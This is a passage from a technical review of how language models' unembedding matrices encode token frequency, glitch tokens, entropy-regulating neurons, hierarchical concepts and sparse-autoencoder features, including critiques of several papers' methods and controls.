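| GPT-2, estimated direction | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, estimated direction | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-J, estimated direction | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The edits worked well in GPT-2 and GPT-J but were off by a factor of about 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2, a direction estimated from only two text samples was good enough for precise edits. This suggests that h has a fairly stable component along the direction, because otherwise the same edit would have very different effects across contexts.

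Cho and colleagues also conclude that the frequency encoding is orthogonal to any encoding of meaning, because the edits barely changed the text the models generated. That conclusion seems too strong, since each edit changed only one of about 50,000 rows, and edits in a random direction disturbed GPT-2's text just as little on their measure.

Some neurons act on the output through this same frequency pattern. A neuron is a unit in a feed-forward block that adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of final-layer neurons in Pythia-410M with their averages, and measured how much of the effect on the output disappeared when they held the logits fixed along the pattern of log token frequencies. A substantial part of the effect disappeared for a small group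 of neurons, which they call token frequency neurons.

One of these neurons, when more active, moves the model's output closer to the token frequency distribution. Surprisingly, it does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

### Token groups from the SVD

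Miyashita looked for meaning in the top directions. He computed the SVD of three output matrices as stored, which gives every token a score on every direction. For each of the first 30 directions, he listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores and computed a coherence score, the average cosine between those tokens' rows.

| Model | First singular value | Second | Ratio | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
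| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 |

In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction picks out punctuation and common words such as "the", "and" and "to". Later ones pick out Chinese characters, numbers, or capitalised software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Gemma-2-2B has directions for French plural adjectives and for adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". Its most coherent groups consist of English words written with the long s (ſ), which printers stopped using around 1800. Several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's most coherent directions pick out Korean characters.

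The groups are easy to recognise, but the tokens in many of them share a spelling pattern at least as clearly as a meaning. Miyashita describes "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED" as formal specification vocabulary, but the same list contains "SOME" and "LOCAL", and all of its tokens are in capitals. Another GPT-OSS-120B group consists almost entirely of tokens that start with a hyphen or a slash, such as "-One" and "/Open".

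The singular values are harder to interpret, because Miyashita didn't subtract the mean row. When the rows share a large component, the first singular direction mostly points along it. In the three-token example, the singular values of the original rows have a ratio of 1.22. Adding (2, 0) to every row raises the ratio to 3.08 without changing any probability. The ratios of 3.82, 5.92 and 1.90 may therefore largely reflect the length of each model's mean row. Miyashita reads them as signs of different approaches to choosing training data, but we can't conclude that from the ratios.

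The coherence score measures the similarity of tokens that were picked for scoring high on the same direction. A related problem is that it is not compared with the similarity of randomly chosen tokens. In a random matrix of Gemma's size, picking tokens this way would produce an average cosine of only about 0.01, so selection alone does not explain the groups. But the rows of the real matrix share a common mean, so even randomly chosen tokens may have similar rows.

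Miyashita's other figures allow a rough estimate of how similar the rows are. For each token, he also summed the absolute values of its projections onto all d directions. The averages of these sums give a minimum for the typical row length, so the first direction can account for at most 44% of the rows' total squared length in Gemma-2-2B, 22% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7% in GPT-OSS-120B. If the rows have similar lengths, the average cosine between random tokens can't be much higher than these shares. The mean coherence scores of 0.39, 0.25 and 0.14 are in the same order, and Gemma's is below its limit of 0.44, so much of the difference between the models could come from the mean row. Gemma's long-s groups score about 0.88, well above what the mean row could explain.

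Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions is also difficult. In Gemma-2-2B, the token groups stayed the same and no coherence score changed by more than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several groups of brackets and punctuation turned into groups of words from several languages, and Miyashita concludes that instruction tuning restructured the matrix.

A much smaller change could produce the same result. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and a list of the highest-scoring tokens shows only one end of the direction. If the software returned the opposite sign for the tuned model, the list would switch to the tokens at the other end. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are also close together, falling from 22.9 to 14.3, and a slight change to a matrix can mix or reorder directions with similar singular values. Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of directions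 would avoid both problems.

Miyashita also reports offensive vocabulary on several Qwen directions in both versions, but he withheld the tokens, so readers can't check this finding from the paper. He suggests that Google may have trained Gemma to concentrate its spectrum, but calls this pure speculation.

### Rows of under-trained tokens

The long-s groups may not show that old printed books had a dominant influence on Gemma's matrix, although Miyashita takes them as evidence of it. The SVD counts each vocabulary entry once, however often it occurs in text. A few thousand rare tokens can therefore produce a large singular value if their rows are nearly parallel, and there is good reason to think they are.

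Developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller text collection before they train the model, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the training text. Researchers call these under-trained or glitch tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model given such a token as input can produce garbled or invented output. Land and Bartolo searched the published data used to build the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a coding model, and traced several long tokens to a single document that repeated a string of placeholder text.

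If a token never comes next in the training text, training only pushes its row away from h. All such rows get similar pushes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this direction also lets the model give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct.

Their method for detecting under-trained tokens in tied models follows from this. They average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, then rank all other tokens by the cosine between their row and that average. For untied models, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, which often shrinks towards zero when a token never appears. They then test each token in the top 2% with three prompts that repeat it many times, and count it as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

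In OLMo 1.7, whose training data is public, the measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% found 175 of those 191.

The number of such tokens depends heavily on how well the tokenizer fits the training data. Pythia-6.7B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had 14 confirmed cases among 993 candidates. OLMo 1.7 uses the same tokenizer with different training data and had 178 confirmed cases in the main results. Gemma 2B had 3,161 among 5,117 candidates. Subtracting the mean row first raised Gemma's count to 3,310 and made little difference in the other models tested, so the method doesn't depend on the rows lying in a narrow cone.

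Land and Bartolo found that the under-trained tokens in the first generation of Gemma included many with the long s, such as the German "müſſen". Miyashita analysed the second generation, which has a vocabulary of the same size. If the long-s tokens are under-trained there too, their high coherence could come from a lack of training, which is nearly the opposite of Miyashita's explanation. The fifth and sixth directions, both dominated by long-s words, have singular values of 61 and 56. About 3,000 rows that each extend one unit along a shared direction would produce a singular value of about 55. Counting these tokens in training text, or running Land and Bartolo's prompts on Gemma-2-2B, would help settle the question.

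Several later detectors rely on other signals. As Miyashita describes them, GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of token vectors, GlitchProber uses the model's internal activations, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the next-token prediction as uncertain as possible. Miyashita's own detector flags tokens whose absolute projections have an unusually small sum, so it mostly flags short rows. It flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, including one that Chinese and Japanese users had already reported as a glitch token. He didn't check how the models behave on the flagged tokens, so the detector's accuracy is unknown.

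### What d dimensions can't express

GPT-OSS-120B computes 201,088 logits from the 2,880 numbers in h. Every list of logits it produces therefore lies in a subspace of at most 2,880 dimensions, so the model can't produce most probability distributions over the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues (2018) called this the softmax bottleneck. If we write the log-probabilities for many contexts as a table with one row per context and one column per token, the table's rank can't exceed d + 1. The extra 1 comes from subtracting log Z in each context.

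For example, the two male–female contrasts among the four royal words from the previous section are identical, so the odds of "king" over "queen" always equal the odds of "roi" over "reine". No h can make "king" and "reine" the two most likely words, even if they are the two best continuations of a text. The parallel contrasts that give a concept its direction therefore also restrict what the model can predict.

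A token's row can even prevent it from ever ranking first. If we add "monarch" to the original three-token example with the row (0.5, 0), its row is a weighted average of the others, with weights of 0.375 for "king", 0.375 for "queen" and 0.25 for "apple". Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The same applies to any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

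This should be rare in large models. If the centred rows of a matrix of Gemma's size pointed in random directions, an h parallel to a token's row would rank that token first unless the row was less than about a tenth of the typical length. Real rows don't point in random directions, but the estimate suggests that tokens with very short rows are the ones to check.

A token may also fail to rank first because the network never produces an h that would put it there. When Land and Bartolo tried to make AI21's Jamba produce its start-of-text marker, the highest probability they saw was about 10⁻⁸, although the marker had clearly appeared in training. That low probability doesn't show that the marker's row in the matrix prevents it from ranking first.

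### Directions that barely reach the logits

Cho and colleagues found that some dimensions of the matrix matter much less than others, even though it has far fewer dimensions than tokens. They set columns of the matrix to zero, starting with those least related to average output probability. They could remove 30–40% of the columns before the generated text's similarity to the original model's text fell below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fairly lenient threshold. Removing columns in the reverse order did much more damage from the start.

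Stolfo and colleagues found that moving h along a small group of directions in GPT-2 Small has almost no direct effect on any logit. They folded LayerNorm's gains into the unembedding matrix, subtracted the mean row and computed the SVD. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. They call the space spanned by the directions after that point an effective null space.

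Certain final-layer neurons write almost entirely into this space. Their output weights are unusually large, which is odd for neurons with so little direct effect, since training penalises large weights. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier named them entropy neurons because changing their activation strongly affects the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

Stolfo and colleagues traced this effect to the final normalisation. Adding a large vector in the null space lengthens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. We can see this by giving the three-token example a third coordinate that is zero in every row, and using RMSNorm with all gains set to 1.

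| Residual stream | After RMSNorm | Logits (king, queen, apple) | Probability of "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | (1.22, 1.22, 0) | 2.45, 0, −1.22 | 0.90 |
| (3, 3, 6) | (0.71, 0.71, 1.41) | 1.41, 0, −0.71 | 0.73 |

The ranking stays the same, but the model gives "king" a lower probability. Every row of the matrix is zero in the third coordinate, so that coordinate affects the output only through the normalisation.

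To test this account, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with the normalisation responding as usual and once with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the change, and in some cases most of it.

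Every model family examined had similar neurons, but the strength of the mechanism varied. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes some values, may partly explain the difference. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than an otherwise identical one trained without it, especially among the ten or so smallest. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one pair of small models.

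Their most detailed case is repeated text, where the model can often predict the next token by copying. They took 100-token passages, repeated each one, and stopped one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small from rising above its usual level during the repeat. This lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%, and by up to 20% in naturally occurring repetitions. On ordinary text, the neuron works as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model's prediction is right and preventing large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

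They also disabled an attention head in layer 5 that helps the model continue repeated text, and the neuron's average activation during repeats fell from about 9 to about 4. So a process that starts in the middle of the network changes the output through directions that the matrix barely passes on. Anyone who multiplied this neuron's output vector by W_U and looked at the resulting tokens would conclude that the neuron does very little.

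The bottom directions may also carry signals between layers. Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the part of the residual stream with the smallest singular values the dark subspace. The paper sorts the singular directions into 20 equal bands and defines filters that keep only the upper bands. To test whether the dark part is just noise, it applies these filters to the output of single feed-forward blocks or to the whole residual stream after a layer. Removing noise should leave the loss almost unchanged.

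Stolfo and colleagues report that Cancedda linked these directions to attention sinks, which are positions, such as the first token of a text, that many attention heads attend to when no other position is relevant. If so, attention heads depend on directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts next.

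## Do categories and hierarchies in the rows show how the model represents concepts?

Pairs such as "king" and "queen" give a direction for a concept like male⇒female, but many concepts have no such pairs. For example, "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the linear representation theory to such concepts and derived how the vectors for animal, mammal and bird should be arranged. They found the predicted arrangement in the unembedding rows of two open models. Critics then found much the same arrangement for lists of unrelated words, so how much the result reveals about concepts depends on the controls.

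### How a category gets a vector

Park and colleagues define an attribute such as animal by the set of tokens that have it. Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal token is also an animal token. As in their 2023 paper, moving the final hidden state h along a concept's direction must not affect causally separable concepts. They now also require that the move not change the relative odds of subordinate concepts, so making the next word more likely to be an animal shouldn't favour mammals over birds.

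If moving h along the animal direction leaves the odds of "dog" over "owl" unchanged, the rows for "dog" and "owl" must have the same dot product with that direction. Applied to every such pair, this condition requires all animal tokens to share one dot product with the direction and all other tokens to share another. Subtracting the same suitable vector from every row makes the dot product zero for the non-animals. The animal vector is the unit-length animal direction multiplied by b, the dot product that each animal's row then has with that direction. Because these vectors have definite lengths, it makes sense to add and subtract them.

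Park and colleagues work with centred and whitened rows, so that row-side and hidden-state directions share one space. Take four tokens in four dimensions, with these whitened rows:

| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| owl | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| oak | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The animal vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), which has a dot product of 1/3 with each animal and 0 with "oak". The mammal vector is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives (1/6, 1/6, −1/3, 0), whose dot product with the animal vector is 1/18 + 1/18 − 1/9 = 0.

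Park and colleagues prove that this orthogonality holds whenever such vectors exist. The mammal vector minus the animal vector has the same dot product with every mammal, another with every other animal, and zero with everything else. This difference is therefore the direction for mammals as opposed to other animals, a concept subordinate to animal. Moving along the animal vector must not change the odds of mammals relative to other animals, so the difference must be orthogonal to the animal vector. By similar arguments, bird minus mammal is orthogonal to animal and to animal minus plant, and mammal minus animal is orthogonal to dog minus mammal.

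For a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, they use the polytope whose corners are the value vectors. If the model can give the values any set of probabilities, this polytope must be a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Three vectors on one line wouldn't be enough, because moving along the line couldn't make one value more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

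### The WordNet results

To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They matched each entry, such as mammal, to the tokens for all the words at or below it in the hierarchy, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept entries with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. Results were largely the same for LLaMA-3-8B, which matters because that model has untied weights, while Gemma-2B's are tied.

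A trained model is unlikely to satisfy the strict condition exactly, so each vector has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is m, the mean of the concept's whitened rows. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

vector = (e · m) e, where e is the unit vector along C⁻¹m

Here C is the covariance of the concept's rows. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ from one another. Most concepts have far fewer words than the model has dimensions (2,048), so the paper uses a shrinkage estimate of C, which pulls it towards equal spread in all directions. If the spread is exactly equal, the formula gives the plain mean. In the paper's comparison, the plain mean separated concepts less cleanly because the words' projections onto it were more scattered.

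Their main control shuffled the rows, giving each token another token's row while leaving the word lists unchanged. The following values are approximate readings from their plots.

| Measurement | Original rows | Shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their concept's vector, as a share of its length | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | substantial | near 0 |
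| Cosine between child minus parent and parent, all words used | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, with 70% of the words drawn separately for each concept | near 0 | around −0.2 |

For the first measurement, they estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The result is good evidence that the rows for a category's words have something in common, since the shuffled rows show no such effect. But it may overstate how well the vectors generalise to new words, because the lists contain several forms of the same word. For example, "dog" could help to estimate the animal vector while "dogs" served as a test. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove this problem.

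### Made-up categories are orthogonal too

The third measurement, which is the one the theory is about, came out the same for shuffled rows. This fits the objection that Golechha and colleagues raise in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. To test it, they reran the published code on new word lists. One set had a list for each of six emotions, such as joy and sadness. Another had five "nonsense" categories of around 100 unrelated words each, including a list that began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both sets gave plots much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed a simplex. An earlier, shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports the same two tests. *Intricacies* adds a test on a random, untrained matrix, which again produced both the orthogonality and the polytopes.

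The emotion test is the weakest of the three. Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to have negative projections onto the sadness vector, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections were spread around zero. This result fits Park and colleagues' theory, in which a word that lacks an attribute has a projection of zero onto that attribute's vector. The results from the nonsense lists and the untrained matrix are harder to dismiss, because neither contains any meaning that the geometry could reflect.

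A simplified derivation using plain averages shows why they behave like this. Let T be any set of n tokens and S any subset of T with m tokens. Suppose every whitened row has squared length L and any two different rows are orthogonal.

1. The dot product of T's mean with itself is a sum over all pairs of tokens in T, divided by n². Only the n pairs that match a token with itself contribute, so the result is nL/n² = L/n.
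2. The dot product of S's mean with T's mean is a sum over pairs with one token from each set, divided by mn. Each of the m tokens in S matches itself once, so the result is mL/(mn) = L/n.
3. The dot product of (mean of S − mean of T) with the mean of T is therefore L/n − L/n = 0.

This orthogonality doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. In the four-token example, we can call "dog", "owl" and "oak" a category and "dog" and "oak" a subcategory, and the difference between the two groups' means is still orthogonal to the larger category's mean. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with the letters a to f, which they divide into "bleggs" and "rubes", with three kinds of blegg. They prove that whitening makes the rows exactly orthogonal when the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so any consistent hierarchy then satisfies the theorem.

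Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so its rows can't all be orthogonal, but they are close to orthogonal on average. If whitened rows have equal lengths, the average squared cosine over all pairs is exactly 1/d. In 2,048 dimensions, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.022, the same as for random vectors. Particular pairs such as "dog" and "dogs" can be much more similar, but the derivation holds approximately for an arbitrary list of words.

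Park and colleagues' estimator isn't a plain mean, so the derivation doesn't apply to it exactly. The difference should be small for shuffled rows, because the rows of a random list spread about equally in all directions. They give essentially the same derivation in an appendix, also using means, to explain why their shuffled rows came out orthogonal.

The simplices are even easier to obtain. Any three vectors that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and a few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex. Finding one for {mammal, bird, fish} is therefore very weak evidence of how the model represents those concepts. The plots of individual words have a similar weakness. A reader pointed out in a comment under Golechha and colleagues' post that the mammal words were also used to compute the animal direction, so they were bound to score high on both directions.

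### Do the extra controls answer the objection?

Park and colleagues don't mention the critique in the version of their paper published at ICLR 2025, but they address the same worry with two controls. In one, they replace the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine then moves far from zero, and they conclude that the orthogonality isn't just a by-product of high-dimensional space.

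That conclusion doesn't follow, because near-orthogonality in high dimensions predicts the observed departure from zero. If the child vector c and the random parent p are unrelated, they are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of c − p with p is about −|p|². If the two vectors also have the same length, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71.

The other control is the 70% sample in the last row of the table. The derivation requires the child's words to be a subset of the parent's, and drawing the words separately for each concept breaks that condition. The cosine for shuffled rows falls to about −0.2, while the cosine for the original rows stays near zero. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

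Extending the derivation shows what this control measures. With separate 70% samples, the dot product of the two means is still L/n on average, but the parent mean's dot product with itself rises to L/(0.7n) because it averages over fewer words. If the child has half as many words as the parent, the cosine is −0.24, close to the observed value. A little similarity between the parent category's words would bring the cosine most of the way back to zero. If their rows had an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the same calculation would give −0.08 for a parent with 100 words and a child with 50.

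So the 70% control does show that words in a category have similar trained rows, but it doesn't separately show that the model arranges parents and children at right angles. The orthogonality also disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the rows without whitening them.

The same caution applies to their intervention results. They added a unit-length vector for a parent contrast to h and calculated how much the log-odds between pairs of tokens changed. Adding this vector should not affect the child contrast.

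| Parent contrast | Change for parent | Child contrast | Change for child |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal⇒food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete⇒player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across token pairs. All of these changes are dot products between the vectors and the rows, so they don't depend on the text or the layers' computations. Park and colleagues also estimated the vectors from the same words they tested. If whitened rows were mutually orthogonal, the difference between the means of two arbitrary lists would produce a parent change of about 9 for lists of 50 words, or 4.5 for lists of 200. For the child contrasts, any unit vector changes the log-odds of a random pair of tokens by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.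 The scientist⇒contestant result looks larger than chance would produce, but judging the others would require a shuffled version of the table.

Held-out words project onto the vector for their own category, and sibling categories have similar vectors. Both findings survive the random baseline, since neither appears when the rows are shuffled. The similarity between sibling categories doesn't follow from the orthogonality theorem, because in the four-token example the vectors for mammal and bird satisfy the theorem but have a cosine of zero. The rows therefore contain graded similarity that follows the WordNet hierarchy. Tokens with similar rows get similar logits in any context, so this similarity shows which words the model treats alike as outputs, but not whether any layer computes with a concept of animal.

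### A hierarchy from word counts

Related words might have similar rows simply because they appear together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this idea into a theory. They begin with a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than their individual frequencies would predict:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

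P_i is the probability of word i, and P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j within the same short window of text. M_ij is zero if the words occur independently, and is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j) when that ratio is near one. The main eigenvectors of the matrix M approximately determine the vectors produced by word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word.

Their central assumption is that M_ij depends mainly on the distance between two words in the WordNet tree. In their data, the average M_ij falls roughly exponentially as this distance grows. For instance, "tree" and "plant" co-occur more often than "tree" and "organism".

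If M depends only on distance in a regular tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves it unchanged. From this symmetry, Nava and Wyart prove that each eigenvector can be chosen either to vary only with depth in the tree, or to contrast the two branches below a single node. If M is also positive and falls with distance, the strongest contrasts come in order from broad to fine. Their example is a tree of seven words, with "plant" and "animal" under "organism", "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The curve that they fitted is 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance), and it gives these leading eigenvalues:

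| Eigenvector | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| First | nothing (all seven words have the same sign) | 3.47 |
| Second | plants from animals | 2.71 |
| Third and fourth | flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |

Nava and Wyart looked for this pattern in word2vec vectors and in the whitened rows of Gemma 2B. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each root word, using only words with a single meaning within their candidate list. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is equally valid. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the whole subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors with the predicted one. Both kinds of vector matched the theory substantially better than they did with shuffled labels. The conclusions were similar without whitening, so the objection about whitening doesn't apply to the broad-to-fine pattern, although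 it still applies to Park and colleagues' orthogonality, which depends on whitening.

They also applied Park and colleagues' orthogonality test to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines between each parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference were again near zero, and moved well away from zero when they shuffled the parents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since arbitrary word lists can pass the same test.

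Park and colleagues argue that hierarchical geometry arises because concept vectors serve to change one concept without changing others. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same geometry from a table of word counts, where nothing serves that purpose. The geometry therefore isn't evidence of a mechanism devoted to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry exists and may be useful to the model.

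It is less certain that co-occurrence is the cause in Gemma. The theorems apply to any set of vectors whose similarity falls with distance in the tree, whatever made them similar. Nava and Wyart also acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers are trained. An experiment could settle this by training models on text with altered co-occurrence statistics and checking whether the rows change to match.

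### Concepts as bundles of attributes

All these studies define a concept by listing its members. They are also limited to single-token words, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so they can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Bo Xiong avoids both restrictions by defining concepts through their attributes. A bird, for example, is something that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs.

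Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. A concept is the region above the thresholds of all its attributes, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller and the concept more specific. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives their "meet", which contains the things that belong to both. Their "join" is the most specific concept that covers both. A system of concepts with these two operations is called a lattice.

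Xiong proves that thresholded attributes always produce a lattice. The proof holds for any table that records which objects have which attributes, even a random one, so evidence about how the models represent concepts has to come from the experiments. He tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on five WordNet domains (animals, plants, food, events and cognition). GPT-4o generated the attributes and labels. The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, across all models and domains.

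| Method | Does the object have the attribute? | Is A a kind of B? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted attribute directions | 69.7–83.2% | 57.1–77.1% |
| Baseline using averages | 50.1–68.4% | 50.6–66.7% |
| Random baseline | 45.0–50.1% | 33.3–50.6% |

The fitted directions scored higher than the averages in every comparison except one. The exception was Mistral-7B on whether one plant is a kind of another, where fitted directions scored 57.1% and averages scored 60.5%. Scores were higher for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition.

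The examples of meets are less convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the top results include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", which are dogs but not wolves. For "horse" and "zebra", they include "pony" and "stallion". The operation appears to find words close to the first concept instead of words for things that belong to both. The joins make more sense. For "dog" and "wolf", they include "predator", "animal" and "canine".

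Unlike Park and colleagues, Xiong took his object vectors from the model's last hidden states, averaged over the tokens of each name and over its synonyms. His results therefore show that a linear probe can read many attributes from hidden states, but they don't test the rows of W_U. Xiong also didn't compare his vectors with ones built from word counts, which might do well on the same tests if Nava and Wyart are right about where hierarchical structure comes from.

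## Can interpretable features be learned from the rows alone?

The directions for animal and mammal came from word lists that people wrote in advance. Singular value decomposition needs no lists, but it describes every row with the same directions, which are perpendicular and number at most d. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe each row with different directions from a dictionary much larger than d. If the rows share components, such as one for insects and one for software defects, an SAE might find them without a list of concepts.

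The word "bug" shows why such parts would be useful. One row serves both its senses, while "insect", "insects" and the Chinese word for insect each have their own row, although their predictions have a lot in common. He et al. therefore argue that tokens are too coarse to separate senses and too fine to show what related words share.

### Sparse coding of word vectors

Researchers first tried this approach on the static word vectors of word2vec and a similar method called GloVe. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of one vector per sense:

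v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3

Here v_tie1 is the vector that the clothing sense of "tie" would have had if all its occurrences had been labelled as a separate word. In their theory, each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 for 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 for 30,000.

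The equation alone can't identify the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v_tie. Arora and colleagues therefore required all words to share about 2,000 directions and each word to use only a few of them. The clothing part of "tie" then has to be a direction that also helps rebuild "shoe" and "jacket". According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), they allowed five directions per word and reported that the results captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker does.

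*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used an autoencoder instead. It turned each 300-dimensional vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushed each number towards 0 or 1. Two of the strongest dimensions for "remote" had top words such as "villages" and "mountainous", while a third had "button", "click" and "keyboard", which fits remote controls. In a large crowdsourced test, people found the new dimensions much more interpretable than the original ones.

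There is some reason to expect the same of unembedding rows. Arora and colleagues assume that a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of c · v_w, where c represents the current topic. This is the softmax formula with c in place of the final hidden state h. Training also pulls the row for "bug" towards hidden states from texts about insects and from texts about software. But h also has to determine the next token's grammatical form, capitalisation and spacing, so a dictionary learned from the rows should contain features for these as well as for topics.

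### How Sparse Readout Prism works

Sparse Readout Prism, the method of He and colleagues, fits an SAE to the rows of one model.

1. It subtracts the mean row μ from every row and divides the result by its length. This removes the arbitrary shift and stops long rows from dominating the fit.
2. An encoder computes an activation for each of D features, sets negative activations to zero and keeps only the k largest. This type of SAE is called TopK. The main experiments use k = 256 and a D of 32 times the model's width, which gives 65,536 features for Qwen3.5-2B.
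3. A decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation.
4. The method restores the original length and adds μ back.

The outcome is an equation for each row:

w_v = μ + Σ z_{v,i} d_i + r_v

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, z_{v,i} is how much of it row v contains, and r_v is the residual, the part of the row that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

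Training minimises two main losses. The row loss is the average squared difference between the scaled rows and their reconstructions. The logit loss is measured on text the model processes. At each position, it is the squared relative error in the logit of the highest-scoring token when that token's reconstructed row replaces the original.

The text for the logit loss comes from WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. The SAE trains on rows sampled half uniformly from the vocabulary and half with a preference for tokens that are often among the model's eight most likely predictions on the same text. So the features don't come from the weights alone, and tokens common in English prose have extra influence on them. A method that uses only weights is possible, since *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a dictionary to rows from many training checkpoints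 without running any text.

Taking the dot product of the row equation with h splits a logit into three parts:

h · w_v = h · μ + Σ z_{v,i} (h · d_i) + h · r_v

The first term is an offset shared by all tokens, the sum contains one contribution per feature, and the last term is the residual's contribution. When one logit is subtracted from another, the offset cancels and each feature's coefficient becomes the difference between its coefficients in the two rows. The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains, so how well the features explain a score depends on how small the residual's contribution is.

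In the earlier example about a programmer and a crash, Qwen3.5-2B favoured "bug" over "insect" by 20.37 logits. The features contributed +20.43 logits and the residual −0.06. The features that most favoured "bug" have top tokens related to defects, crashes and debugging. On "The child watched a tiny crawling", the model favoured "bug" over "error" by 7.7 logits. Features for mosquitoes and bees supported "bug", but the residual contributed 1.4 logits, more than in the first example.

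Ranking the rows by similarity to a contrast is much less informative. For "bug" minus "insect", the closest rows are mostly "Bug", "bugs", "BUG" and other variants of the two words. Tokens such as "glitch" and "flaw" rank lower, with about half the similarity of the top rows. For "bug" minus "error", the top 30 are all variants or translations.

### How accurately do the features reproduce the scores?

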